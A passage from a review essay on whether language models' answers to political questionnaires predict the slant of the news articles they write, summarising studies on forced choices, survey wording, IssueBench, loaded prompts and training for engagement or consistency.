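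The lean is much smaller in the articles than in the choices. GPT-4o went from 98% left in its choices to 51% in its articles, which is close enough to half that it could be chance. Yoo and Shin think this is because they told the models to refer to the opinions supplied, which leaned right as often as left. For example, a model might choose "Millford should limit rents" over "Owners should set their own rents" every time. Given nine landlords and one tenant to quote, it could still write an article against the limit, because most of those people opposed it.

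Lopsided material can't be the whole explanation, however. When the ten remarks were evenly split between left and right, most of the models wrote more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. But the two Qwen models stayed fairly balanced, even though they had chosen the left statement at least 93% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how differently the models' preferences carried over. Suppose a model lets its own preference decide a fraction *w* of its articles and follows its material in the rest, which lean left half the time. Then

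left share of articles = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5

where *p* is the share of left statements it chose. With the figures above, *w* is about 2% for GPT-4o, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The models probably don't work this way, but these three gave similar answers, and their articles require very different values of *w*. For Mistral Small, no value fits, because its articles leaned slightly left without a left-wing preference to account for it.

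### The ranking breaks down

GPT-4o made the most left-wing choices in the forced-choice test and has the lowest minority score, while Mistral Small made the fewest and has the third-highest score. A newsroom that relied on that test would have picked Mistral Small and rejected GPT-4o first, although GPT-4o's articles were more evenly divided.

Yoo and Shin write that the tendency to side with a favoured minority is stronger in models with pronounced political preferences. That fits DeepSeek-R1-Distill and GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4o or the two Qwen models, which had equally pronounced preferences and showed no reliable tendency to side with a favoured minority.

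GPT-4o's choices didn't predict its articles topic by topic either. It wrote more right-leaning than left-leaning articles on 16 of the 31 topics. But it chose the right-wing statement only about 22 times in the whole test, and favouring the right on a topic required at least 19 of 36 choices, so it could have favoured the right on at most one topic. So on at least 15 of the 16 topics, it mostly chose the left-wing statement but wrote more right-leaning articles. The margins on individual topics may be small, since each has only 50 articles, but a strong link between choices and articles would have produced fewer such mismatches.

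The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen2.5 32B. Both were trained from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the first by DeepSeek on text from the larger DeepSeek-R1 and the second by Alibaba to follow instructions. The two models chose the left statement 95% and 93% of the time, but the left share in their articles was 64% for one and 51% for the other. Later training can apparently change how a model writes news from partisan material without much changing its answers to political questions. One pair isn't enough to show how often this happens.

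### What a score of 49% means

Mistral Small's 49% on the forced choice could reflect political balance, or it could have other causes. The left statement came first about half the time, so a model that always chose the first statement would score about 50%. So would a model that always chose the blunter statement, because each side had the blunter one equally often.

Yoo and Shin found that GPT-4o gave the same answer 98% of the time when only the wording of the question changed, while Mistral Small did so 75% of the time. Mistral Small's figure fell to 69% when the explicitness of the statements changed, so its 49% partly reflects choices that varied with the presentation. Its articles leaned left by a wider margin than GPT-4o's, yet the researchers suggest that this instability also explains why they seem balanced.

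One of the published consistency figures looks wrong. The paper reports that Qwen2.5 72B was only 80% consistent when the wording changed, though 97% of its choices were left-wing. The test had 372 sets of three questions that differed only in wording, so the model made about 33 right-wing choices. Even if each of these fell in a different set, its answers would have agreed in 91% of the sets. Mixtral, with 73% left-wing choices, has a reported consistency of 96%. The two models' figures may have been swapped, in which case Mixtral's answers are less reliable than Qwen's.

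### Seven models are too few for a correlation

A correlation is the usual test of whether stated preferences predict slant. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither measure helps predict the other. The correlation between the forced choices and the minority scores is about 0.07. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is about −0.46, meaning that models with more left-wing choices tended to have lower minority scores.

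Neither number supports a firm conclusion. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around 0.07 runs from about −0.72 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong positive or negative link. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1-Distill alone changes the correlation from 0.07 to −0.21.

The forced-choice results are also too close together to rank most of the models reliably. Five models fall between 92% and 98%, where a difference of a few points may depend on which 93 pairs the researchers happened to draw. And because two of the models come from OpenAI, two come from Mistral, and three build on Qwen2.5, the group contains less independent information than seven unrelated models would.

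Researchers would need about 29 models to have a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5. They could also compare topics within each model, since Mixtral presumably chose the left statement more often on some topics than on others. But Yoo and Shin report only totals for the forced-choice results, so readers can't make that comparison from their paper.

A model that gives strongly left-wing answers does not necessarily write strongly left-leaning news. GPT-4o gave such answers, but its articles did not lean strongly left in this test. The models had to quote supplied opinions, and the prompt told them not to aim for neutrality. In an ordinary news request, a model has fewer opinions from other people to follow, so its own preferences might matter more. But they might matter less if the model follows the conventions of neutral reporting more closely.

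### Models that choose between their own articles

*Through the LLM Looking Glass* uses a procedure its researchers call Socratic probing, in which a model first writes articles on the same subject from opposing sides. The model then reads them without labels, in random order, and answers the question "Which article do you prefer?" The researchers expected a model with a political leaning to pick articles from its own side.

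The political part used 1,000 topics that GPT-4o generated around a US election, with a Democratic and a Republican article on each. The economic part used 1,048 real news headlines, with articles from a socialist and a capitalist perspective. For the headline "How to Focus in a Manic Market", the sample socialist article blames a system that puts profit above stability, and the capitalist one presents the turmoil as an opportunity for investors.

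An early version of the paper gives the number of models as seven in its abstract and list of models, but eight in a figure caption. A later revision adds GPT-4o and reports results for eight models. The other seven are small open models from 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model preferred the Democratic or socialist article when given two to choose from, and how often it picked the Democratic article when asked which of the two was less biased.

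| Model | Preferred the Democratic article | Called the Democratic article less biased | Preferred the socialist article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 53% | 50% |
| Phi-4 14B | 76% | 91% | 49% |
| GLM-4 9B | 74% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 80% | 67% |
| Ministral 8B | 59% | 73% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 52% | 47% |
| Command R7B | 52% | 50% | 45% |

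All eight models preferred the Democratic article more often, although Command R7B's 52% is within the range of chance. On economics, the Western models preferred the socialist article between 45% and 54% of the time. The two Chinese models preferred it more often, Qwen 67% of the time and GLM 59%.

This apparent divide between Chinese and Western models rests on only two Chinese models, and it weakens when the choice includes a third article written without an assigned perspective. With that third option, Qwen chose the socialist article 35% of the time and the capitalist one 27%. The gap was almost the same for Ministral, from the French company Mistral, at 41% and 32%. Only GLM still differed clearly from the Western models, at 45% and 28%.

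As with Llama 2 13B's headlines, a single left–right score would hide differences between issues. GPT-4o strongly preferred Democratic articles but split evenly between socialist and capitalist ones. Qwen preferred Democratic articles less strongly and had the strongest preference for socialist ones.

### Writing or opinion

Suppose a model writes one article for the Millford tenants and one for the landlords, then prefers the tenants' article. It may favour the tenants' side, but it may also have written that article better and prefer it for its clearer argument. A single preference score does not separate the model's opinion from the quality of its writing.

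GPT-4o and Command R7B also judged each other's political articles. GPT-4o preferred the Democratic article 79% of the time when judging its own texts, but only 44% of the time when judging Command R7B's. A fixed preference for Democratic positions should have carried over to Command R7B's articles, so the 79% must depend heavily on how GPT-4o wrote the two sides.

*Through the LLM Looking Glass* suggests that the drop occurs because models write more persuasively for the side they favour, and a judge with the opposite leaning finds their articles less persuasive. But Command R7B had almost no leaning. It chose the Democratic article 52% of the time among its own texts and 53% among GPT-4o's, and the researchers suspect that these near-even results come from a poor grasp of bias.

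Command R7B's articles may have been too alike. Human annotators sorted a sample of the economic articles into socialist, neutral and capitalist, and they agreed barely more often than chance on Command R7B's (a kappa of 0.04). If its Democratic and Republican articles were just as hard to tell apart, GPT-4o would have had to choose on other grounds, and the 44% would be weak evidence of its politics. Qwen, which otherwise preferred socialist articles, also chose about evenly between Command R7B's socialist and capitalist ones. The paper's table gives 52% for the socialist side, but its text gives that figure for the capitalist side.

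Another result also suggests that the preference depends on how the articles are written. In the main runs, the request itself specified, for example, a Democratic article. In some other runs, the researchers put the political side in the model's standing instructions, making it "a Democratic journalist", for example, and then made an ordinary request. Most models showed a weaker preference in these runs, although the judge was asked the same question. The preference presumably weakened because the change in instructions altered the articles.

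The wording of the question has a large effect too. GPT-4o preferred the Democratic article 79% of the time but called it less biased only 53% of the time, while Phi-4 preferred it 76% of the time and called it less biased 91% of the time. On economics, GPT-4o showed no preference but called the capitalist article less biased in 94% of cases. "Prefer" could refer to style, usefulness or agreement, and the models gave only a number, without a reason.

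These results show that a model's stated preference depends on which texts it is choosing between, so a single measurement isn't enough to compare with its articles. GPT-4o chose the left side 98% of the time between Yoo and Shin's short statements, 79% between its own articles and 44% between another model's articles. The 98% figure comes from a different study, which may have used a different version of GPT-4o, but the other two figures come from the same study.

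These preferences don't show how a model writes when nobody assigns it a side. Each model also wrote on every topic without a stated perspective, but the researchers treat these articles as neutral and use them as a third option without measuring their slant.

When asked which of the three political articles was least biased, Phi-4 chose the one without an assigned perspective 60% of the time, the Democratic one 41% and the Republican one 4% (the shares add up to 105%). GLM, Ministral and Qwen showed a similar gap between the two parties. GPT-4o chose the article without an assigned perspective 98% of the time. Phi-4, GLM, Ministral and Qwen may treat Democratic positions as neutral. Their articles without an assigned perspective may also be so similar to their Democratic ones that the models often confused the two, which would mean that the articles without an assigned perspective lean left.

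Bang and colleagues' method for headlines could distinguish these explanations, using the Democratic and Republican articles as anchors. Comparing each model's measured slant with its answers to political questions on the same topics would test whether stated opinions and unprompted slant are correlated.

### Agreement between separate studies

The leftward shifts that Trhlik and Stenetorp found are consistent with earlier questionnaire studies that placed models left of centre. This is weaker evidence of a link between models' opinions and their articles than either study above could provide, because the opinions and articles come from different groups of models. Even models with the same name may differ, since developers update them and the questionnaires may have tested an earlier version.

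Yoo and Shin's figures show how misleading such a combination can be. GPT-4o made left-wing choices 98% of the time when tested on its opinions, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill's news articles leaned clearly left. If one team had tested only the first and another only the second, their results would have seemed to support each other strongly, even though GPT-4o's own articles did not show the same clear left lean.

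The tasks and scales also differ. A questionnaire places a model relative to a political centre or to parties' positions, whereas a leftward bias shift may only mean that the model moved right-leaning stories to the centre. When nearly all models fall on the same side of both measures, the measures could also easily agree in direction by coincidence, and that agreement doesn't show whether the models with the most left-wing answers write the most left-leaning news.

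A better approach is to apply several measures to the same systems, as *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) does. It compares the language that chatbots generate with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro did with newspapers. It also measures the sentiment towards political figures in the chatbots' open-ended text and gives the chatbots three political questionnaires. The texts are not news articles, so the results would not directly answer the question here, but the same design would work for news.

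The paper combines its measures to assess political bias more fully. Researchers would have to keep the measures separate to find out whether a model's opinions predict its writing. A model that gives left-wing answers but writes even-handed text gets the same average score as one whose answers and text both lean mildly left, though only the second model's answers match its writing.

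## How far questionnaire results carry over to free writing

Researchers have given political questionnaires to far more language models than they have tested on news articles. The questionnaire results would be a useful guide to a model's journalism if they carried over to free writing, where the model composes its own text instead of choosing from listed answers. Yoo and Shin's comparison found little sign that the results carry over, but it covered only seven models and one unusual prompt. Other studies have tested the link with essays, blog posts and opinion pieces, but not news reports specifically.

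### Dropping the forced choice

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to ten models from 2023. The test has 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts that made the model pick an answer.

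When Röttger and colleagues listed the four answers without requiring the models to pick one, most models avoided choosing. Two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 together picked an answer once in 248 attempts. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one about three-quarters of the time. Two of the researchers read 100 responses that didn't count as answers. In 95% of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were outright refusals. The model gave arguments for both sides in 63% and for one side in 22%.

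The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions. The last one included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't comply. GPT-3.5 usually complied with such instructions, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying once the prompt included bad consequences.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model has to be forced to take a side, the side it takes is poor evidence of its political values. This argument is weaker for headlines. They rarely have room for both sides, so a preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose could still matter.

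Small changes in wording also moved the results. The researchers asked the question in ten ways, for example by replacing "your opinion" with "your view". GPT-3.5 ranged from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis, where lower numbers are further left, and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis, where lower numbers are more libertarian. It gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. For both models, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter with all ten wordings.

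In the final experiment, the same two models responded to the propositions in free text. The prompts described ten situations, such as writing a blog post, speaking on a podcast or contributing a commentary to a newspaper, and required a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

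About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions moved the models from left to right, and most of those on social propositions moved them from authoritarian to libertarian. The economic changes could come from the models disagreeing more often in free writing, rather than from favouring the economic right. A left-leaning model agrees mostly with left-wing propositions, so most of its switches from agreement to disagreement would be moves to the right.

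The same habit could explain the libertarian shift. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's scoring and found that agreement points the same way on 31 of the 43 social propositions. Most of the social propositions express authoritarian views, such as that children should above all learn to accept discipline, so a model that disagreed with everything would look libertarian. (The paper describes this result as authoritarian, but the direction looks reversed.)

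### A questionnaire with better foundations

The Political Compass is a weak test even when people take it. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test's makers have published little about how they developed it, and that it includes irrelevant propositions, such as one on astrology. The paper compares the test with political statements from the World Values Survey, an international survey that social scientists have used for decades.

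They put 89 statements from the two sources to 11 models from 2023 and early 2024. Each statement appeared in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version that expressed the opposite political view. With ten ways of introducing each version and three runs of every prompt, this produced 88,110 responses. Nearly all were free text, which a classifier labelled as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the statements from one political side *d*, the researchers calculated

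bias(*d*) = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*)

where *A*, *D* and *N* are the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral responses. The overall score is

political bias = [bias(right) − bias(left)] / 2

which runs from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so bias(left) is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, bias(right) is −0.2, and the overall score is −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score zero, so a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing can't pass for a political position.

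None of the models clearly leaned right. Base models scored near zero, and instruction tuning moved all three open model families left. GPT-4 was close to the centre, while GPT-3.5 was well to the left. The Political Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's overall lean and the cultural lean of several other models. The two questionnaires ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones.

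The base models' scores near zero are less reliable than they look. One Llama base model appeared moderately left-wing with one introduction and strongly right-wing with another. The instruction-tuned models other than GPT-3.5 varied less. Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of all responses because the classifier's confidence in them was too low.

The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models matches what Trhlik and Stenetorp found in news articles. But GPT-4 scored to the right of GPT-3.5 on Faulborn's questionnaires and to the left of it in the news articles. The two teams may have used different versions of the models, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a newsroom that used the questionnaires to choose the less left-leaning model would have picked GPT-4, whose articles leaned further left.

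### Newer tests of the same problem

How closely a model's survey answers match human opinion can also depend on the method. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models' answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in several countries. He scaled the answers to every question from 0 to 1 and measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and a population's. Britons and Americans differ by 0.009 on this measure, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069.

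A Mistral 7B model that explained its answers before giving them differed from Americans by 0.022 when it generated text with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, and by 0.188 when it always picked the most likely next word. The first setting put it about as close to Americans as other Western populations are, and the second put it further away than Iranians. People who hold one view often hold certain others, and even in the first setting, the model's pattern of such links differed from the American one by more than any two countries' patterns differed from each other.

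Debevc and colleagues measured how far a questionnaire's language, wording, answer format and other features move a model's position on the Political Compass. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of these features for each setup. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average. The language often moved the result by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but it seldom changed the basic pattern. The researchers interpret the movement as measurement drift rather than a different set of political views in each language. A model's position also changed when it wrote out an answer before choosing an option.

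They also show why a score near the centre can mislead. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero on both axes, as a model answering at random would. Only half of its economic answers pointed left, as expected by chance, compared with 71% for the largest Gemma model. The small model was probably barely responding to the content of the propositions, rather than giving moderate answers. If such a model wrote slanted news, nobody could predict the slant from its questionnaire score.

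The most direct test of whether questionnaires predict everyday responses concerns personal values and personality, not politics. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models standard questionnaires. They then calculated how likely each model was to produce each of five possible replies to 104 real questions. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values and traits the replies expressed.

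A given model's values ranked similarly on two questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between a questionnaire and the model's likely replies was only about 0.3. For personality traits, the correlation was 0.77 between questionnaires and 0.11 to 0.26 between questionnaires and likely replies. People's questionnaire results helped predict which of the replies they identified with, so the two kinds of test are somewhat related.

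Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, which lets models give consistent, socially desirable answers. When they rewrote the items to be less obvious, the answers became less consistent. A political questionnaire could have the same weakness. An item such as "Governments should limit rents" is plainly meant to elicit a political opinion, unlike a request for a report on the Millford council meeting.

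### Millions of writing requests

A more realistic method starts from what people ask models to write. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) searched 1.77 million real user prompts for requests to write about a political issue. Annotators removed the issue from each request and kept the rest, including spelling mistakes, which left 3,916 different templates, such as "write a blog about". The researchers combined these with 212 issues, each in neutral, positive and negative versions ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), to get 2.49 million prompts.

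The study tested eight models available in November 2024, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, along with GPT-4o mini. Each model wrote five responses to every prompt from a sample of 1,000 templates. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, or as a refusal. Its labels were less reliable for degree than for direction, but it almost never confused a favourable text with an unfavourable one.

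With neutral wording, at least half of GPT-4o mini's texts took the same stance on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 issues, favourable on 67 and unfavourable on 44. Twenty-five of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies such as fascism, where taking a side is uncontroversial. But even if the model took a side on all 25, it also did so on 86 others. It wrote most favourably about social justice and the environment.

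All eight models behaved almost alike. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which the largest Qwen model was less critical than the others. Qwen was the only family developed mainly in China. All the prompts were in English, so the result doesn't show what Qwen writes about China in Chinese.

For 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with US voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. They scored both from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share of texts or voters opposed from the share in support. On 17 of the 20 issues, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On half the issues, the models were more extreme than either party. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly divided (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5.

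The comparison with voters needs some care. A score of +0.9 means that nearly all of a model's texts support a policy, but they may support it weakly or mention drawbacks. The voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not be typical of US politics. Still, the study is good evidence that a lean can appear in free writing when the request doesn't mention a side.

When the prompt mentioned a side, models mostly took that side but often added some of the opposing case. GPT-4o mini did this for 77 of the positively worded issues and 86 of the negatively worded ones. The more favourable its texts on an issue were with neutral wording, the harder it was to get purely negative ones.

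*IssueBench* gives less guidance on news articles because its results combine all the formats in its templates, and essays, papers, stories and scripts are among the most common. A model that wrote balanced news reports but one-sided blog posts could still get a one-sided score. Comparing responses to the templates for news articles and blog posts on the same issues would show whether the format affects slant.

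### When the request itself leans

The wording of the issues may explain some of the pattern. The five issues that GPT-4o mini treated most neutrally include "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", which are topics for discussion. The five that it treated most favourably include "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which are goals. Someone who asks for an essay on the reduction of carbon emissions probably expects to read how to achieve it.

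*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples. Both sets include requests for writing, information and opinions on climate change, immigration, AI adoption and three international conflicts. Three people judged the model-written prompts about as realistic as real ones and more realistic than the templated ones.

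GPT 5.4 mini, released in March 2026, answered both sets. Three other models rated each answer on a five-point scale, and Chalkidis subtracted 3 from the average to get a lean between −2 and +2. The table shows the size and direction of the lean for writing requests that were meant to be neutral.

| Topic | Side favoured | Templated prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Urgent action | 1.56 | 0.06 |
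| Russia and Ukraine | Ukraine | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Immigration | More open policy | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Israel and the Palestinians | Palestinians | 0.32 | 0.00 |

On the other two topics, both methods gave scores close to zero. Across all topics and types of request, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templated prompts and 0.07 with model-written ones. xAI's Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

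Chalkidis attributes the difference mainly to the phrases that fill the templates. His "neutral" phrase for the war in Ukraine was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which suggests who is at fault. It is hard to keep a phrase free of stance when it has to fit grammatically into 50 templates and have three political versions. But these phrases are his own, so the experiment doesn't show how much too high the original *IssueBench* scores are.

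The scores near zero may not be the true ones either. One of the model-written prompts asks what a fair solution would look like "that both Israelis and Palestinians could actually accept", which is practically a request for a balanced answer. If many of the neutral prompts were like this, the model may have been following instructions, just as it did when a prompt took a side. When asked for texts that favoured urgent climate action, it scored −1.98 with both methods, almost the end of the scale.

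Chalkidis concludes that writing requests largely measure compliance, and that requests for information or opinions reveal more. This applies mainly to prompts that take a side, because an ordinary request for a news report gives the model no side to comply with. But a newsroom's notes can contain loaded phrases as easily as a prompt template can.

Chalkidis also cites research that has found geopolitical biases in models, including a 2026 study by Lim and Röttger. His own results show why such studies need to test several descriptions of a conflict, especially when they compare languages.

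### The case for questionnaires

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the Political Compass questionnaire gives researchers a consistent way to compare many models, though it accepts that the test misses much of what a model would write in its own words. It cites a 2024 study by David Rozado, which found that models leaned in the same direction on several tests.

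The critics' own results partly support this. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant when the wording changed, and the rankings from Faulborn's two questionnaires were fairly similar. A lean that persists across hundreds of prompts, as with the larger Gemma and Qwen models, is unlikely to come from one badly worded question. The questionnaires are therefore less reliable for a model's exact position than for its general direction.

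There is also evidence that a political lean can affect other tasks. Feng, Park and colleagues gave the Political Compass to 14 models and tested several wordings in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). According to Debevc and colleagues, the study traced political bias from training text to the systems that detect hate speech and misinformation. This makes it harder to dismiss questionnaire results as meaningless.

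Detecting hate speech is a classification task, however, so a tilt in labels doesn't show how a model would frame a story or whom it would quote. Debevc and colleagues also gave models a political role before they labelled hate speech. The role had a modest effect compared with model size and the group targeted. They conclude that a model's position on the political compass doesn't translate simply into bias in other tasks.

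A stable lean in a model's questionnaire answers is most useful to a newsroom as a reason to check the model's articles. A newsroom can also detect a change between two versions of a model by comparing their answers to the same questions under the same conditions. The lean is less useful for choosing between models, because most lean in the same direction and their exact order changes with the test.

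### Why answers and articles might differ

Researchers have tested the effect of the forced choice most thoroughly. Removing it left many models without a usable score. But it can't be the only reason questionnaire answers differ from free writing. The free-writing prompts of Röttger and colleagues also demanded a clear stance, and the models still reversed their answers on about a third of the propositions.

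A model that refuses to answer a questionnaire can evidently still write political text. España-Bonet also gave the Political Compass to the chatbots that wrote the newspaper articles in her study. According to the review by Röttger and colleagues, Bard gave left-libertarian answers, while ChatGPT declined to express opinions. Yet her English classifier labelled similar shares of the two chatbots' August 2023 articles as left.

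Some researchers fill in the missing answers. Rozado, for example, put each question to a model up to ten times and chose an answer at random if none was valid. Random answers pull the score towards the centre, so a model that often refuses can look moderate. Researchers have counted refusals in several studies, but they haven't measured how much of the difference between a model's questionnaire answers and its articles is due to refusals.

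Models may also recognise a test and answer it differently from an ordinary request. Results from Song and colleagues' rewritten questionnaires support this for values and personality. Chalkidis found that models distinguished templated prompts from realistic ones more sharply than people did, but he did not test whether this changed the models' answers.

One likely reason models lean less in news is that they are given facts to work from, but researchers have only partly tested this. *IssueBench* gives a model only an issue, so the model has to choose every fact and argument itself, whereas a journalist's notes would leave it fewer choices. Yoo and Shin varied the opinions that a model could quote but always supplied some, so their experiment can't show how much the supplied material reduced the models' own lean.

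None of these studies tested whether news conventions keep reports balanced when the model has a political leaning. Röttger's prompts included a newspaper commentary, but that format calls for an opinion. Researchers could test the effect of news conventions by giving a model the same notes on the Millford vote and asking it for a news report, an opinion column and a blog post. If only the report were balanced, news conventions would be the best explanation.

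Finally, some of the gap may come from the measurements, because researchers score answers and articles on different scales. Comparing the models' rankings instead of their scores avoids this problem, but rankings contain errors too. Faulborn's two questionnaires didn't rank the models identically, so even a perfect measure of slant in news would probably not match either ranking exactly.

Song and colleagues measured how well two questionnaires agreed with each other and how well each predicted the models' replies. The questionnaires agreed with each other so much better than they predicted the replies that measurement error in the questionnaires could hardly explain the gap. A similar study of news would need to give each model two political questionnaires and collect a set of articles from it.

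## What increases or reduces slant in generated news

Comparing two models can show that one writes more slanted text, but seldom why, because the models differ in many ways at once. Researchers learn more about causes when they change one thing, such as a phrase in the request or the goal of training, and measure the slant again. If adding a loaded phrase increases the slant, the phrase is a cause. Researchers learn less about the cause from a successful remedy, because extra training that removes slant may only hide what produced it.

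### Loaded wording in the request

Trhlik and Stenetorp explicitly prompted models to take a left-wing or right-wing side. Real users more often hint at a side, for example by writing "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether such hints move a model's answers towards the user's side, an effect they call ideological mimicry. They tested ten models on ten disputed topics from the United States, Britain and Australia. Seven of the models were open, and the others were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

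| Kind of hint | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | Military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion" | Military aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation" |
| Premise | How do immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits? | How does immigration lower wages and take jobs from Americans? |
| User's description | The user is liberal | The user is conservative |

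The models answered on a five-point scale. When the hint was a term or a premise, they also wrote answers of up to 50 words, which three model judges scored on the same scale. Opposing terms moved the answers apart by an average of 0.74 points, and opposing premises by 1.14. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

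Such shifts only sometimes change which side an answer supports. Among the open models, changing the terms reversed the side in 24% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of written ones. For the commercial models, the figures were 7.3% and 1.2%, and most of the multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna. The 9.8% figure is uncertain because it ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

The result for premises is harder to interpret. A model asked how immigration lowers wages will naturally list ways it might, and a judge will score that answer as opposed to immigration. The score shows that the model followed the question's premise, but not that it would recommend a stricter immigration policy.

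Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used survey-style questions and short answers, not news text. In a newsroom, the closest equivalent to those questions is a press release or a reporter's notes. If the notes mention "the Kiev regime", a model might repeat the phrase and slant the article even if its position didn't change. Researchers could test this by giving a model the notes on the Millford vote twice, once with "rent protection" and once with "price controls", and comparing the wording and choice of facts in the two articles.

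### Training a model to attract readers

People can deliberately train a model to write slanted news. In *Viable Threat on News Reading*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained two early models on articles that a classifier had labelled left or right. Readers could hardly tell excerpts of the resulting partisan news from human writing. Slant can also be a side effect of a nonpolitical goal, such as attracting readers.

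Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite 13,508 widely shared New York Times articles to make them more engaging, and then less engaging. The same model rated every version from 1 to 10 for engagement and for polarisation (how politically divisive the article was).

| Version | Average engagement | Average polarisation |
|---|---|---|
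| Original | 7.68 | 5.53 |
| More engaging | 8.99 | 5.89 |
| Less engaging | 3.10 | 3.09 |

The engaging versions scored only 0.36 points higher on polarisation on average. The median rose from 6 to 7, which makes the change look larger than it was. There is stronger evidence of a link between engagement and polarisation in the individual articles. Those whose engagement rose more also tended to become more polarising, even after the researchers controlled for topic. The dull versions scored much lower on polarisation, which may be partly because some of them left out the political dispute.

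The polarisation score is an imperfect measure of slant, because a fair report on a bitter dispute could also count as divisive. Cheng and her co-authors argue that the score mostly captures leftward slant here, because the New York Times ranges from neutral to left-leaning. A version of the rating that asked about left-leaning bias gave largely consistent results. Human ratings of about 1,000 articles correlated well with the model's (0.72 for polarisation). But all the engagement scores are judgements about the text, so they don't measure whether people clicked or kept reading.

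The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 3 8B, for the same job. In the simpler method, the training data contain pairs of rewrites, and the model learns to make the more engaging one more likely. The resulting model wrote articles that were more engaging but also more polarising. To prevent this, the researchers added a second objective and had the model maximise

*w* × engagement reward + (1 − *w*) × polarisation reward

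where the second reward is higher for less polarising text, and *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much engagement matters. Suppose a lively article on the Millford vote earns 9 for engagement and 3 for low polarisation, while a calmer one earns 8 and 7. With *w* at 0.9, the lively article wins by 8.4 to 7.9. With *w* at 0.5, the calmer one wins by 7.5 to 6.

The model with both objectives made articles more engaging without significantly increasing polarisation. It did this mainly by adjusting features that affect polarisation strongly and engagement less, such as provocative language and the number of perspectives in an article. The two goals are only partly separable, because articles became less engaging when the researchers put more weight on limiting polarisation.

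This method is meant to preserve an outlet's editorial stance, which need not be neutral. A left-leaning article should stay about as left-leaning as it was. The method would suit a newspaper that wants livelier copy, but a small rise in polarisation doesn't mean the result is balanced.

### Training for consistent treatment

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to reduce slant directly. Their starting point is that a single answer may look reasonable even if a model treats the two sides differently. A model that criticises capitalism bluntly but surrounds its criticism of socialism with caveats shows its slant only in the comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as follows:

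1. They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.
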